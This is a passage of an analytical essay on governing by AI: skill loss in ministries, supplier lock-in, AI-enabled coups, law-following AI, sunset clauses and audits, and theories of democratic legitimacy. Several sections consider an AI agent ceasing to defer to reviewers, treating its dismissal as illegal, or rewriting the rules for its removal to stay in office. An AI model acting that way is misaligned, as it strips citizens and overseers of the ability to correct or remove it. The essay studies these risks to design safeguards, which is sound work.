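Officials' skills may be the first thing a government loses. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a finance ministry has 200 economists who could set tax rates without the agent, 8 per cent of them leave each year, and the ministry replaces none of them. About 87 remain after ten years. If running the tax system takes at least 50, the ministry loses the ability to run it without the agent in the seventeenth year, even though nobody chose this and parliament still has the legal right to dismiss the agent.

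The loss of skills also gives the agent less reason to defer. If its reviewers' error rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, an agent like the one in the off-switch game stops waiting for them once it is 70 per cent confident, instead of 90. It may be right to do so, because the reviewers have become less reliable.

The state may also depend on a single supplier. A contract that lets the government leave at any time is of little use if no other company can run the system, or if moving the data would take three years. The supplier can then raise its price, and its business decisions affect the government. OpenAI had good reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but a government that had planned its next budget around that model would have had no say in the decision. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of safeguards from the research organisation Forethought, includes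 guaranteed access to any government-led AI project, so that one company does not control all of its components.

Citizens' bargaining power is harder to protect. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, according to historical research that Kulveit and colleagues cite. They compare a highly automated state to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If citizens pay 80 per cent of a state's taxes, and a tenth of them, who normally pay average amounts, go on a tax strike, the state loses 8 per cent of its tax revenue. If companies that run on AI pay most of the taxes and citizens pay only 10 per cent, the same strike costs the state 1 per cent.

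If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people would have an income, but they would depend on the state for it, and the state would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments that insist on human decision-makers to fall behind rival states that do not. They regard limits on the use of AI mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

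### Whether people would let it happen

The economist Tyler Cowen is unconvinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that any individual would be helpless against a society that united against him, but that societies rarely do, and he sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would unite that way either. He expects cheap, widely owned AI and "checks and balances forever".

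Cowen's argument is a good reply to the fear that AI systems will conspire, but Kulveit and colleagues do not predict a conspiracy. The finance ministry in their example would lose its economists even if the AI systems never communicated with each other. Cowen's argument also depends on there being many systems with many owners, so it supports dividing authority among several systems and counts against letting one system govern a whole country.

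Tom Davidson makes a more detailed case in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may disappear, but expects that some people will keep their capital, which AI could invest for them, and that governments will be able to tax what AI systems earn. He cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their systems were aligned. They would have truthful advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

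If forty people control the government's AI system and the other ten million citizens have no way to apply pressure, the public cannot take back the system's authority, even if the forty can. People can also keep formal power but lose actual control. British ministers still act in the name of the King, who decides almost none of what they do.

Davidson also thinks society can respond to gradual problems as they appear, perhaps with the help of AI. He may be right, since the finance ministry would have had sixteen years of warning, provided that someone was tracking the number of economists and had the money to hire more. He adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good because people are often selfish and incompetent. This is a reason to delegate, but not to make the delegation permanent, since people might be wrong about the alignment.

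In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out politics. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have organised against technologies before, redirected them and sometimes declined to use them. The objection is plausible, and resistance may well start before AI systems are very capable, because people react to what they expect. But automation weakens strikes and refusals to cooperate, so resistance has better prospects if it starts early.

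People can also act on false beliefs. Jedlička cites the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. The public could likewise remove an AI system that was governing well. Any effective power of removal will sometimes be used mistakenly, and the harm is modest if officials can run the country competently afterwards.

### Whose agent it is

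The discussion so far has treated the public as the agent's principal, but in practice a particular government would buy the system, write its instructions and decide who may change them. Forethought warns that alignment is no protection against a coup, because an AI perfectly aligned with the leader staging it would help him succeed. Davidson considers this kind of coup a bigger danger than gradual disempowerment, and he wrote a 2025 report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

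Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators voted within hours to end martial law, and some commanders refused orders. Forethought believes their refusals probably prevented something worse. The legislators' vote mattered too, so the case does not show that refusals alone can stop a coup, but it does show why a leader would prefer subordinates who never refuse.

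Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of five commanders, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five obey is about 17 per cent. If five copies of one AI system replace them and all respond identically, the chance rises to 70 per cent, even though each copy is as likely to refuse as each commander was. If the developers have trained the system to be loyal, the chance is close to 100 per cent. The real difference would be smaller because human commanders also influence one another. But a leader would still have to persuade them one at a time.

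Automation also removes obstacles that work more slowly. A large bureaucracy delays and dilutes what a leader wants, and Forethought counts this friction among the historical limits on power. The expense of surveillance has been another limit, and cheap data processing could let a government prosecute its opponents on an unprecedented scale. The AI supplier would have difficulty detecting this, because government contracts often forbid it to keep any data.

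A system can serve its sponsors without a coup. In Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discuss how the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Removing outdated rules can be a neutral task, and Ireland has done it with human staff. But the American project's supporters openly wanted less regulation, so Schneier and Sanders call the AI "an agent of human proponents with a partisan agenda". They do not blame the technology, and think a different administration could use it to shorten the queue for disability benefits.

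Whoever chooses the exponent q, the sample of citizens and the list of permitted actions for a system that maximises social welfare can also favour one side without changing the algorithm. An opposition party would have good reason to ask for control over some of these choices before accepting the results as the public interest.

### An agent that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, to be designed to refuse illegal actions, even when their principals order them. It calls agents without this property "AI henchmen" and argues that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

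Punishment after the fact is a weak deterrent in government because immunity rules often protect both officials and the state. The proposal also restores something the law of agency takes for granted. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this law developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law and remain answerable for breaking it. Software cannot be sent to prison for forging a document on instruction, as an employee can.

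Earlier plans for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, since current systems can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them with some reliability. If the proposal worked, it could improve on human officials. A system that refused 99 per cent of clearly unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than the five commanders, who together stop about 83 per cent.

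That figure would need evidence. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it state power. The verification would have to rely largely on tests, but a system may recognise that it is being tested, and testers can only simulate a coup.

It is also unclear what obeying the law means for a machine. Many offences depend on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawyers cannot simply apply that concept to AI systems. Some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of trading agents might learn to evade rules written to stop people from manipulating financial markets.

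Strict obedience can also cause problems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) list "perfect enforcement" among the risks that more than forty scholars discussed. Suppose a legislature set a fine of €200 for a minor offence when the police caught one offender in fifty. The average fine per offence was €4. If AI agents detect and fine every offender, that average rises to €200, although the legislature never voted for a harsher law.

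Forethought supports law-following AI but lists basic open questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should decide whether an action would probably break them. In South Korea, the order came from an elected president who claimed emergency powers. An AI commander would have had to decide that night, before any court had ruled, whether the declaration was valid. If it refused too readily, it would hold a veto over elected leaders.

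Authority is hardest to take back from an agent that considers its own dismissal illegal. Designers could avoid this problem by letting the agent refuse orders to act but not orders to stop. But a leader planning a coup could then switch off the law-following agent and install an obedient one, so the leader should not be able to replace it alone. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, and the same rule would suit replacing a governing agent.

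Refusing illegal orders also does little to restrain a system that writes the laws. If the system is allowed to change the rules for its own dismissal, it can stay in office indefinitely without breaking the law. The rules for dismissal must be in a constitution that the system has no authority to amend.

### Conditions that someone can check

Nobody can inspect a promise that people will stay in control, but auditors can check some of the arrangements that make it possible.

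An expiry date is the easiest safeguard to verify. If the agent's authority ends after four years unless parliament renews it, a leader who wants to keep the agent needs a majority. If its authority continues until parliament revokes it, he only has to prevent a majority from voting to revoke it. In a chamber of 100 members, 50 loyal votes are enough to block a revocation but not to pass a renewal. Forethought includes sunset clauses of this kind in its plan for government-led AI projects, along with mandatory external audits.

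The expiry date raises the question of whether the agent's objective should include welfare after its term. If the objective excludes it, the agent has no stake in the renewal vote, but it may neglect what comes afterwards. Over a three-year term, the tax cut from the earlier example, which gave 0.8 in the first year and 0.5 after that, beats the cautious schedule's constant 0.6 by 1.73 to 1.71. Including later welfare is probably better for the public finances, but it again gives the agent a reason to influence who governs next, which makes the other safeguards more important.

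Limited scope means that the agent may decide only what is on a written list. The list should exclude the agent's own term and contract, the courts, the electoral commission's budget and the official statistics. Auditors can compare the list with the system's actual access to accounts and software. Side effects are harder to exclude. For example, an agent that sets taxes affects how much money there is for everything else.

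Officials can show that they are able to take over from the agent by actually doing so. A finance ministry might run the tax system without the agent for one month a year, at an unannounced date, and publish the results. This would reveal the loss of economists long before the seventeenth year. But the ministry would have to pay people for work the agent could do more cheaply, and a government looking for savings will be tempted to cancel the exercise after a few uneventful years.

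The same exercise can test whether the state can switch suppliers. A second company's system should be able to take over within a period set in the contract, using the state's own copy of the data. Auditors would have to check what each supplier relies on, because two suppliers that rent the same underlying model or the same data centre could fail at the same time.

Public logs should record each decision, the options the agent rejected, the forecast it relied on and every change to its instructions. Forethought proposes comprehensively logging the American government's use of AI, giving the logs the legal status of federal records, and automatically warning oversight bodies when a system behaves suspiciously. Like Caputo, it expects written reasoning to make AI systems easier to audit than officials. Public logs could include tax decisions in full, except for personal details. Military and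 intelligence logs would have to stay secret, so a court or a parliamentary committee would need access to them.

All of these checks need inspectors the government cannot fire for reporting a failure. Schneier on Security notes that the Trump administration fired independent inspectors general in 2025, while it was expanding its use of AI. A constitution that delegates authority to an AI system could let the opposition appoint the auditors and end the delegation automatically unless the auditors certify the system by a fixed date.

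## Whether good decisions would justify rule without elections

Suppose a government met every technical condition: its world model was accurate, auditors had verified the filter, and officials could still run the country without the system. It would still be unclear whether people had a duty to obey the tax schedules the system set. Legitimacy, the moral right to make binding decisions, is different from being good at making them. A neighbour may know better than two parents which school would suit their child, but that does not entitle her to enrol the child there.

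Theories of legitimacy disagree about whether good results can create a right to rule. Instrumental theories judge a form of government only by its consequences, while procedural theories look at how it reaches decisions, for example whether everyone has an equal vote. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) argues that both matter, because relying on either alone leads to odd conclusions. If only outcomes mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, and if only procedure mattered, no one could criticize a respectful process that led to terrible decisions.

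### The case for handing over power

The case for rule by an AI system starts from an instrumental theory of legitimacy. *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (Arneson, 2003) argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. Arneson agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But on his theory this depends on which governments produce the best consequences, so a new kind of government could change the conclusion.

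A theory that judges governments by their results compares each system with the alternatives. Arneson (2019) points out in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* that a defender of undemocratic rule in Canada would only have to show that it would produce slightly better results than every other system, even if those results were not good. The theory also leaves open which results count. They could be people's well-being, the distribution of resources, or how far people treat one another as equals. Since democracy comes in degrees, the best arrangement might take some decisions away from voters and leave them the rest.

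The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that voters choose badly because most of them are ignorant or biased about politics. He holds that citizens have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. He takes seriously epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to educated people.

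Intelligent voters can be ignorant about policy because they gain so little from learning about it. Suppose the better of two tax plans would leave a voter €1,000 better off than the other, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. If she cares only about her own income, finding out which plan is better is worth a hundredth of a cent to her.

A large electorate can still be right more often than its individual members. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 49 per cent chance, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Brennan thinks voters make many of their mistakes in the same direction, in which case adding more voters doesn't help.

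Human experts have flaws of their own. They have interests to protect, and they tend to come from the same social groups. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, suggests that an AI system might avoid some of these problems, since it has no nature for power to corrupt. Together, these claims give the following argument:

1. The form of government with the best results of all feasible ones has the right to rule.
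2. Elected governments fall well short of the best results, because voters know little and politicians pursue their own interests.
3. An AI system could know far more and would have no interests of its own.
4. So an AI system could come to have the right to rule.

Sætra tests a version of this argument by imagining a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People tell it their goals, and in rigorous tests its policies achieve them much better than those of human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra argues that no group would have reason to object to the rule of a box that no human had made. He also considers five objections to a human-made system and concludes that none defeats the proposal, provided that people still set society's fundamental goals and that there are mechanisms for control and backup.

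His conclusion is limited, because its main premise is only that AI is better than people at finding the best policies "in certain areas", and he did not believe that the AI of 2020 could support such a government. In a later Pondering AI interview, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says government always contains some technocracy and some democracy, but "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

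*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, a forum essay that concentrates on honesty, suggests that AI could help organisations stay free of corruption with 99.99 per cent reliability, and that human oversight probably could not achieve this even for a team of 20 people. If each of the 20 had an independent 99 per cent chance of staying honest for a year, the chance that all of them did would be about 82 per cent. Raising that to 99.99 per cent would require each member to be about 99.9995 per cent reliable. But the essay proposes that AI advise leaders and help auditors watch them. In a reply to a reader, its author does not recommend replacing top executives with AI "anytime soon".

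Forethought has also published an argument for going further, based on the claim that AI systems will make much better decisions than people on a range of important subjects. The writer worries that AI could lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, and so wants systems that revise their moral judgments as they reflect. Such a system could avoid a mistake that everyone alive today is making, but it would also pursue aims that nobody had voted for, so citizens would need even more reason to trust it.

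The weakest part of the argument is its comparison with an unaided parliament, since an elected parliament could take advice from the same system. Suppose yearly welfare is 0.60 under parliament alone, 0.68 under parliament with the system's advice, and 0.70 under the system. Handing power to the system then adds only 0.02 over an advised parliament, compared with 0.10 over an unaided one. To justify ending elections on the basis of better results, supporters would have to show that elected politicians will keep rejecting good advice, and that the resulting losses outweigh the danger of being unable to vote out a bad ruler.

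### Equal say

Many philosophers value an equal vote for more than its results. Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what those interests are, and each person's judgment is fallible and tends to favour the kind of life she knows. If some people's judgment settles the matter for everyone, the others can reasonably suspect that their interests count for less. Christiano concludes that unless each person has an equal say, a society cannot treat its members as equals in a way they can all see.

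An AI system does not have a way of life to protect, which removes one source of bias. But the people who chose its welfare formula and training data do, and citizens would have no more reason to trust their impartiality than a minister's.

Niko Kolodny, whose theory Arneson discusses, bases democracy on an ideal of social equality. He holds that nobody should have to live as the inferior of someone who has more power or authority, or who receives more consideration because of attributes such as a family name. Where unequal relations are unavoidable, they are less bad if everyone has equal influence on the rules that govern them.

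Arneson replies that elections may not be the best way to achieve social equality. He asks readers to imagine mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland with a permanent Protestant majority that passes laws subordinating Catholics. Every Catholic can vote and speak freely, but the society is still rigidly hierarchical. He then imagines a society whose leader has no rivals and uses his power to keep everyone else on equal terms. Apart from the leader's own position, this society comes closer to social equality than the first.

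The reply shows that equal votes do not guarantee social equality. It works less well as an argument for undemocratic rule, because it compares a bad democracy with an unusually good dictatorship. Nothing in the leader's position makes him use his power well or gives the others a remedy if he stops.

A detail of Kolodny's theory seems to support the case for an AI ruler more. Arneson explains in a footnote that the theory requires citizens to have equal influence on political decisions, but doesn't require them to have any. If a random process settled political questions and no citizen could manipulate it, everyone would equally have no influence, and nobody would be anyone's inferior. An AI system that no citizen could influence would apparently satisfy the theory in the same way. Sætra similarly says that people under such a system would be equally deprived of a part in forming policy.

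But if no citizen can influence a system, no citizen can switch it off. For the public to be able to take authority back, somebody must control the switch, the contract and the list of permitted actions, and whoever does has more influence than everyone else. To make that influence equal, every citizen needs an equal vote on these matters. A removable AI ruler therefore needs something very like an election to satisfy Kolodny's theory, even if the system makes every decision between votes.

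Another objection is that people need to take part in politics to live well, a view often traced to Aristotle. Sætra answers that most citizens of large democracies hardly take part now, and that politics might become more accessible if it dealt only with fundamental values. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful because many people get involved in politics over a specific issue, such as a school closure or a dangerous road, and the system would decide those issues.

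Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same to you. Such power conflicts with individual liberty, with equality between people and with a society's control over its own future. He therefore asks what those in power use it for, how they use it and who they are. Having a competent ruler with good aims settles only the first question. Using power properly also requires limits, known rules and a way for people to challenge decisions and replace those in power. On the third question, he holds that rulers have the right to govern only if the governed have authorised them through a democratic process.

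Lazar rejects Arneson's view that competence is enough, but he writes that a sufficiently good end could justify undemocratic means. In his view, something would still be wrong with using them, and the justification fails if less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. The advised parliament therefore matters for procedural theories too, because if it can get most of the benefit, that benefit cannot justify ending elections.

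### Why knowing better may not be enough

David Estlund concedes more to the instrumentalist than Christiano or Kolodny do. He accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. In Danaher's reconstruction, Estlund's argument about epistocracy begins with two plausible claims, that some political outcomes are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. These claims seem to imply that a government is more likely to be legitimate if those people have most of the power. Estlund rejects this inference because he thinks the justification for political power must be acceptable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

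Suppose everyone agrees that the AI system forecasts the economy better than any human. It predicts that a 50 per cent inheritance tax would raise average satisfaction from 6.3 to 6.5. Carla believes the forecast but thinks the state has no right to tax gifts between parents and children. Her objection does not depend on the forecast, so the system's expertise gives her no reason to accept its authority on this question.

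Estlund's test needs some limit on whose objections count, or one unreasonable person could veto any government, and whoever sets that limit has a good deal of power. Critics can also point out that some apparently reasonable people, Brennan among them, reject equal voting. Estlund answers that equal voting needs less justification because it does not rank citizens by wisdom. This is persuasive when the alternative is extra votes for graduates, since everyone else would have to accept an official judgment that they are politically inferior. It is less clearly persuasive when the alternative is rule by an AI system, because that would rank all human beings equally, below the system.

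Another of Estlund's arguments does apply to AI systems. Even if educated people judge politics better on average, they may share biases that nobody has identified, so a reasonable person can refuse to be ruled by them without proving any particular bias. She could refuse to be ruled by an AI system on the same grounds if its training data came mostly from certain countries and classes. However, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues, as Danaher reports, that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice, and that a privileged majority may dislike automation for that reason. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build the same prejudices into a system, but he thinks careful designers might be able to reduce them.

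Estlund's objection is much weaker where people agree on the aim and can check the record. Several European countries already link the pension age to life expectancy. If an AI system had forecast life expectancy better than government statisticians for twenty years, people of every party could confirm this, and a parliament could reasonably let the system's forecast set the pension age. No such record could show that the system was right about how to weigh pensioners' interests against workers'.

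### Reasons that people can follow

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. He does not mean that computers seize power. People adopt the algorithms voluntarily because they are faster or more accurate. He distinguishes worries about secret data collection from his own concern, which is that the basis for the decisions may be too complex for people to understand. His argument has two premises:

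1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.

Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. He gives the example of some Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm assigned each item to whatever shelf had space instead of grouping similar products together, as people usually do. The system was apparently more efficient, and everyone understood its purpose, but workers couldn't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that public decision-making could also start with systems that are easy to follow and gradually move beyond human understanding.

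Danaher thinks that respect for people as equals requires that anyone the state can punish be able to examine and criticise the factors behind its decision, though not every technical detail. A government could reply that people need to know only the general idea, for example that a program selects likely tax evaders for an audit, but he thinks this is not enough. He sees three obstacles to this scrutiny. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, machine-learning systems often cannot give reasons for their outputs, and new programs interact with many older ones. A person reviewing such a system's decisions may be unable to second-guess them.

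Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, likewise argue that efficiency and accuracy are not enough to make machine learning legitimate in public authority. On the theory they discuss, the public must also have access to the reasons for a decision, and those reasons must fit the aims of the elected legislature. Access to information does not guarantee access to reasons, since a government could publish every number in a neural network and still leave a taxpayer unable to say why her rate had risen.

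Lazar explains why reasons matter even when nobody complains about a decision. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. You can't tell whether he is a constable, so Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. The town tried to give the constables authority but failed because it appointed them in secret.

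The same reasoning applies to a whole government. Authorisation resembles consent. A person's consent is doubtful if she doesn't know what she is consenting to, and she can withdraw it only if she can tell what is happening. Lazar concludes that rulers owe explanations mainly to the political community, and not only to the people a particular decision affects. They don't have to explain every decision to everyone, but a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the government is using its power within its limits and with proper authority.

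By this standard, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's two proposals differ. In the planning scheme, the stated reason for every decision is that the chosen schedule had the highest estimated welfare. Because this reason never changes, it is close to the general idea that Danaher finds insufficient. The agent could add its forecasts and the citizens' ratings for each schedule, which a citizen could dispute. With the safety filter, an untrusted network makes the choice. If the filter blocks seven of ten schedules, citizens can be told why, but nobody can explain why the network picked one of the other three.

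One of Sætra's replies is that a system is transparent by definition if nothing about it is secret. This addresses the worry about secrecy but not the one about understanding. Another is that demanding explanations would make AI redundant, since people want it to work out what they cannot. But following an explanation is often much easier than finding the solution. Many people who could not design a bridge could follow an engineer's explanation of why a particular design would fall down.

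Sætra's better reply is that people already obey experts they don't understand. A minister can't follow every step her economists took in designing a tax reform, so she judges them by what the reform achieves. Danaher answers that an existing problem is no excuse for a worse one. Sætra says he is not defending an ideal system, only one that might be better than what we have. But he overlooks an advantage of human economists, which is that the minister can ask a rival group of them to examine the reform and explain what is wrong with it. Looking at results is a poor substitute, because they show how the country did under the reform but not how it would have done without it.

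People also need someone to hold responsible. Sætra suggests the companies that make the system, or a human council that supervises it. If a mistaken tax schedule cost a country 3 per cent of its €300 billion annual income, the bill would be €9 billion, which few suppliers could pay. Nor would a fine let citizens choose who decided the next schedule. A council is more promising because voters could replace its members. But voters could fairly blame the council only for mistakes it was able to notice, so the council, like everyone else, would need explanations of the system's decisions.

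### Aims that people form by arguing

The argument from results depends on the premise that politics is a search for the best means to a known end. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity thinks this misunderstands politics. In his view, AI is suited to well-defined problems, whereas political decisions are often about what the problem is. More data or faster computers would not remove this limit, because the answer does not exist until people have argued about it.

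Suppose citizens vote for shorter hospital waiting lists, and the system finds that the cheapest way is to close twelve small rural hospitals and expand three large ones. People in the countryside then realise they would rather wait longer than live an hour from an emergency room. People in the cities learn this, and some change their minds about what would be fair. No survey taken before the proposal could have recorded these views, because nobody held them yet.

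Sætra partly agrees. He writes that the first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and he leaves that task to people. He also accepts that technical questions are political. But this makes it hard to separate the people's task from the system's, because each choice of means, like the hospital closures, can reopen the question of goals.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's scheme partly addresses this, because citizens could rate a society in which the rural hospitals have closed instead of predicting in the abstract what they will care about. The scheme leaves out argument among citizens, though, since each submits her rating without hearing anyone else's. Designers could add a public debate before every round of ratings, but the proof would hold only if the debate changed nobody's tastes.

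Innerarity's objection is strongest for decisions that force a community to choose between ways of life. It has little force for timing traffic lights, where people broadly agree on what they want and can quickly notice mistakes. It also doesn't show that human politicians are good at discovering a community's aims. A government that closes hospitals without consulting anyone has the same fault.

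### Central banks, courts and referendums

Supporters of delegation have three replies to these objections. Elected governments already give binding powers to unelected experts and judges. Citizens could vote to delegate authority to an AI system and vote again to end it. Or they could choose the system's aims and let it decide only how to pursue them. Each reply addresses only some of the objections.

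| Objection | States already use unelected bodies | Citizens vote to begin and end delegation | Citizens choose the aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone should have an equal say | Met if parliament can overrule the body | Largely met | Partly met |
| Knowing better gives no right to rule | Met for narrow tasks | Largely met | Met only if the means raise no moral disputes |
| People cannot follow the reasons | Not met | Not met | Not met |
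| People form their aims by arguing | Met where the aim is settled | Met only at the vote | Met only if they can revise the aims often |

The Bank of England illustrates the first reply. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and a committee of nine unelected people chooses the interest rate. One reason for this arrangement is that politicians may be tempted to cut rates before an election. Expert advice would not remove that temptation, because politicians could ignore it. A parliament with good advice may therefore do clearly worse than an independent body here, and the argument for delegation is strongest in cases like this.

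But the committee works under conditions that an AI ruler would not automatically meet. Its task is narrow, and anyone can compare its target with the published inflation rate. It publishes minutes showing how each member voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write an open letter explaining why. The government can change the target and, in extreme circumstances, give the Bank orders about interest rates. An AI system under the same conditions would be far less objectionable than one that set taxes, benefits and hospital budgets together. Those decisions have no single target, and each takes from some people to give to others.

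Courts have wider powers, but they give written reasons, and a higher court can reverse their decisions. If parliament dislikes how judges have interpreted a law, it can usually change the law for future cases. Constitutional courts are the closest precedent for unelected authority over large moral questions, because they can strike down laws that a parliament has passed, but they are also the most disputed. Because they mostly tell elected governments what they may not do, they are a better precedent for Berdoz and Wattenhofer's safety filter than for an agent that chooses the policies.

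Rost (2026) argues in *A Framework for Governance Under Radical Capability Asymmetry* that there is a deeper difference, because theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are comparable in intelligence. He sets out six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, freedom from domination, keeping decisions as local as possible, and the resilience of institutions. He applies them first to existing institutions and then to a limited authority held by a superintelligent system, which he finds structurally fails four of the six. The assumption of comparable intelligence matters for the comparison with central banks. Outside economists can say that a central bank has made a mistake because they understand the subject about as well as its staff do. Nobody could do this for a system far beyond human ability, but the comparison would still hold for a forecasting system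 only slightly better than a finance ministry.

The second reply, a vote to delegate, directly answers Lazar's question about who has the right to govern. Suppose 55 per cent of voters choose to let the system set taxes for four years. The other 45 per cent are bound by the result, as they are by any election they lose. Each citizen has had an equal say, and nobody has to believe that the system's expertise alone gives it authority.

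A vote to give an AI system authority authorises only what voters understood and can still withdraw. A single referendum would not be enough for a permanent transfer, because it would bind people who were too young to vote in it. Mill argued that the principle of freedom does not entitle a person to sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A majority that ended all future elections would be giving up everyone else's freedom as well as its own. Regular renewal avoids this problem, but a yes-or-no vote every few years does not let voters reject one policy area separately. If the system decides ten areas of policy and voters are happy with nine, they can object to the tenth only by risking the rest. Voters have a similar problem with political parties, but they can write to a member of parliament between elections or found a new party.

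Under the third reply, citizens would decide what the system should pursue, including the political choice of the exponent q. Sætra mentions WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. He reports that the algorithm made the service more efficient and that people considered its results fairer. This is encouraging, but the participants were deciding about only one kind of delivery. A national government would have to ask people to weigh housing against defence and present consumption against future debt, and the weights they chose might determine more than they realised. Unless they could see the results and change the weights, an equal say over the formula would give them little control over their lives.

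None of these replies makes an incomprehensible system understandable. An equal vote on whether to keep the system is worth less if voters cannot tell how well it governs or whether it has stayed within its powers. The objection from opaque reasons is therefore the hardest to avoid by changing institutions, but also the one that better technology could do most to answer.

### What people say they would accept

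Public opinion cannot settle whether an AI system has the right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticise theorists for confusing legitimacy with public acceptance. A population can accept a ruler because it is misinformed or sees no alternative. Acceptance still matters in practice, since a state can hardly collect taxes from people who consider its decisions worthless. A vote to delegate authority to an AI system would also need a majority.

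In the best-known survey, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries in 2021 about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. Among the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were opposed. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60 per cent of Americans were opposed.

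The wording makes these figures hard to interpret. The question combined two proposals, and someone who wants fewer politicians might have agreed without caring much who took the seats. In the university's 2019 survey, only about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the questions also differed greatly. If the 2021 survey sampled each country equally, it had about 250 respondents per country, so a national figure could easily be off by six percentage points. Sampling error could explain the European majority of 51 per cent, but not the gap between Spain and Britain.

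In an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), 572 participants judged decision-making in the European Union by politicians alone, by AI systems alone, or by politicians and AI systems together. They considered the existing arrangement, politicians alone, the most open to citizens' participation. They rated politicians working with AI about the same as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its outcomes. They tended to see decision-making by AI systems alone as illegitimate.

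Respondents in both studies were judging governments they had to imagine, and both studies predate the AI systems people now use every day. Experience could make people more willing to accept an AI system's decisions, as it may have for the players in Koster and colleagues' redistribution game, who tried the AI-designed rule before voting for it.

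## What law and practice allow so far

Albania has had an AI system with the title of minister, called Diella, since September 2025. In October 2026 the country's Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge to it and found that Diella holds no public power of its own. Other countries let computers make decisions that bind individual citizens, but mostly by applying rules that people have already written.

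### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as the virtual assistant of e-Albania, the state's online service portal. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reprints the government's own account, which says that by September 2025 Diella had recorded 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents from the portal carried its digital seal. If these were routine documents, such as birth certificates, Diella was applying fixed rules, because their content is the same whoever seals them.

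The prime minister, Edi Rama, promised far more when he presented his new cabinet that September. He said decisions on public tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that this would make the tenders completely free of corruption. That would have given the system discretion over individual cases, because whoever scores the quality of bids can decide who gets the contract. Suppose two companies bid for a road contract, with 60 points for price and 40 for quality. The first bids €10 million and gets 60 points for price and 25 for quality, or 85 in total. The second bids €11 million and gets 54.5 for price and 32 for quality, or 86.5 in total, so it wins. If its quality score were two points lower, it would lose.

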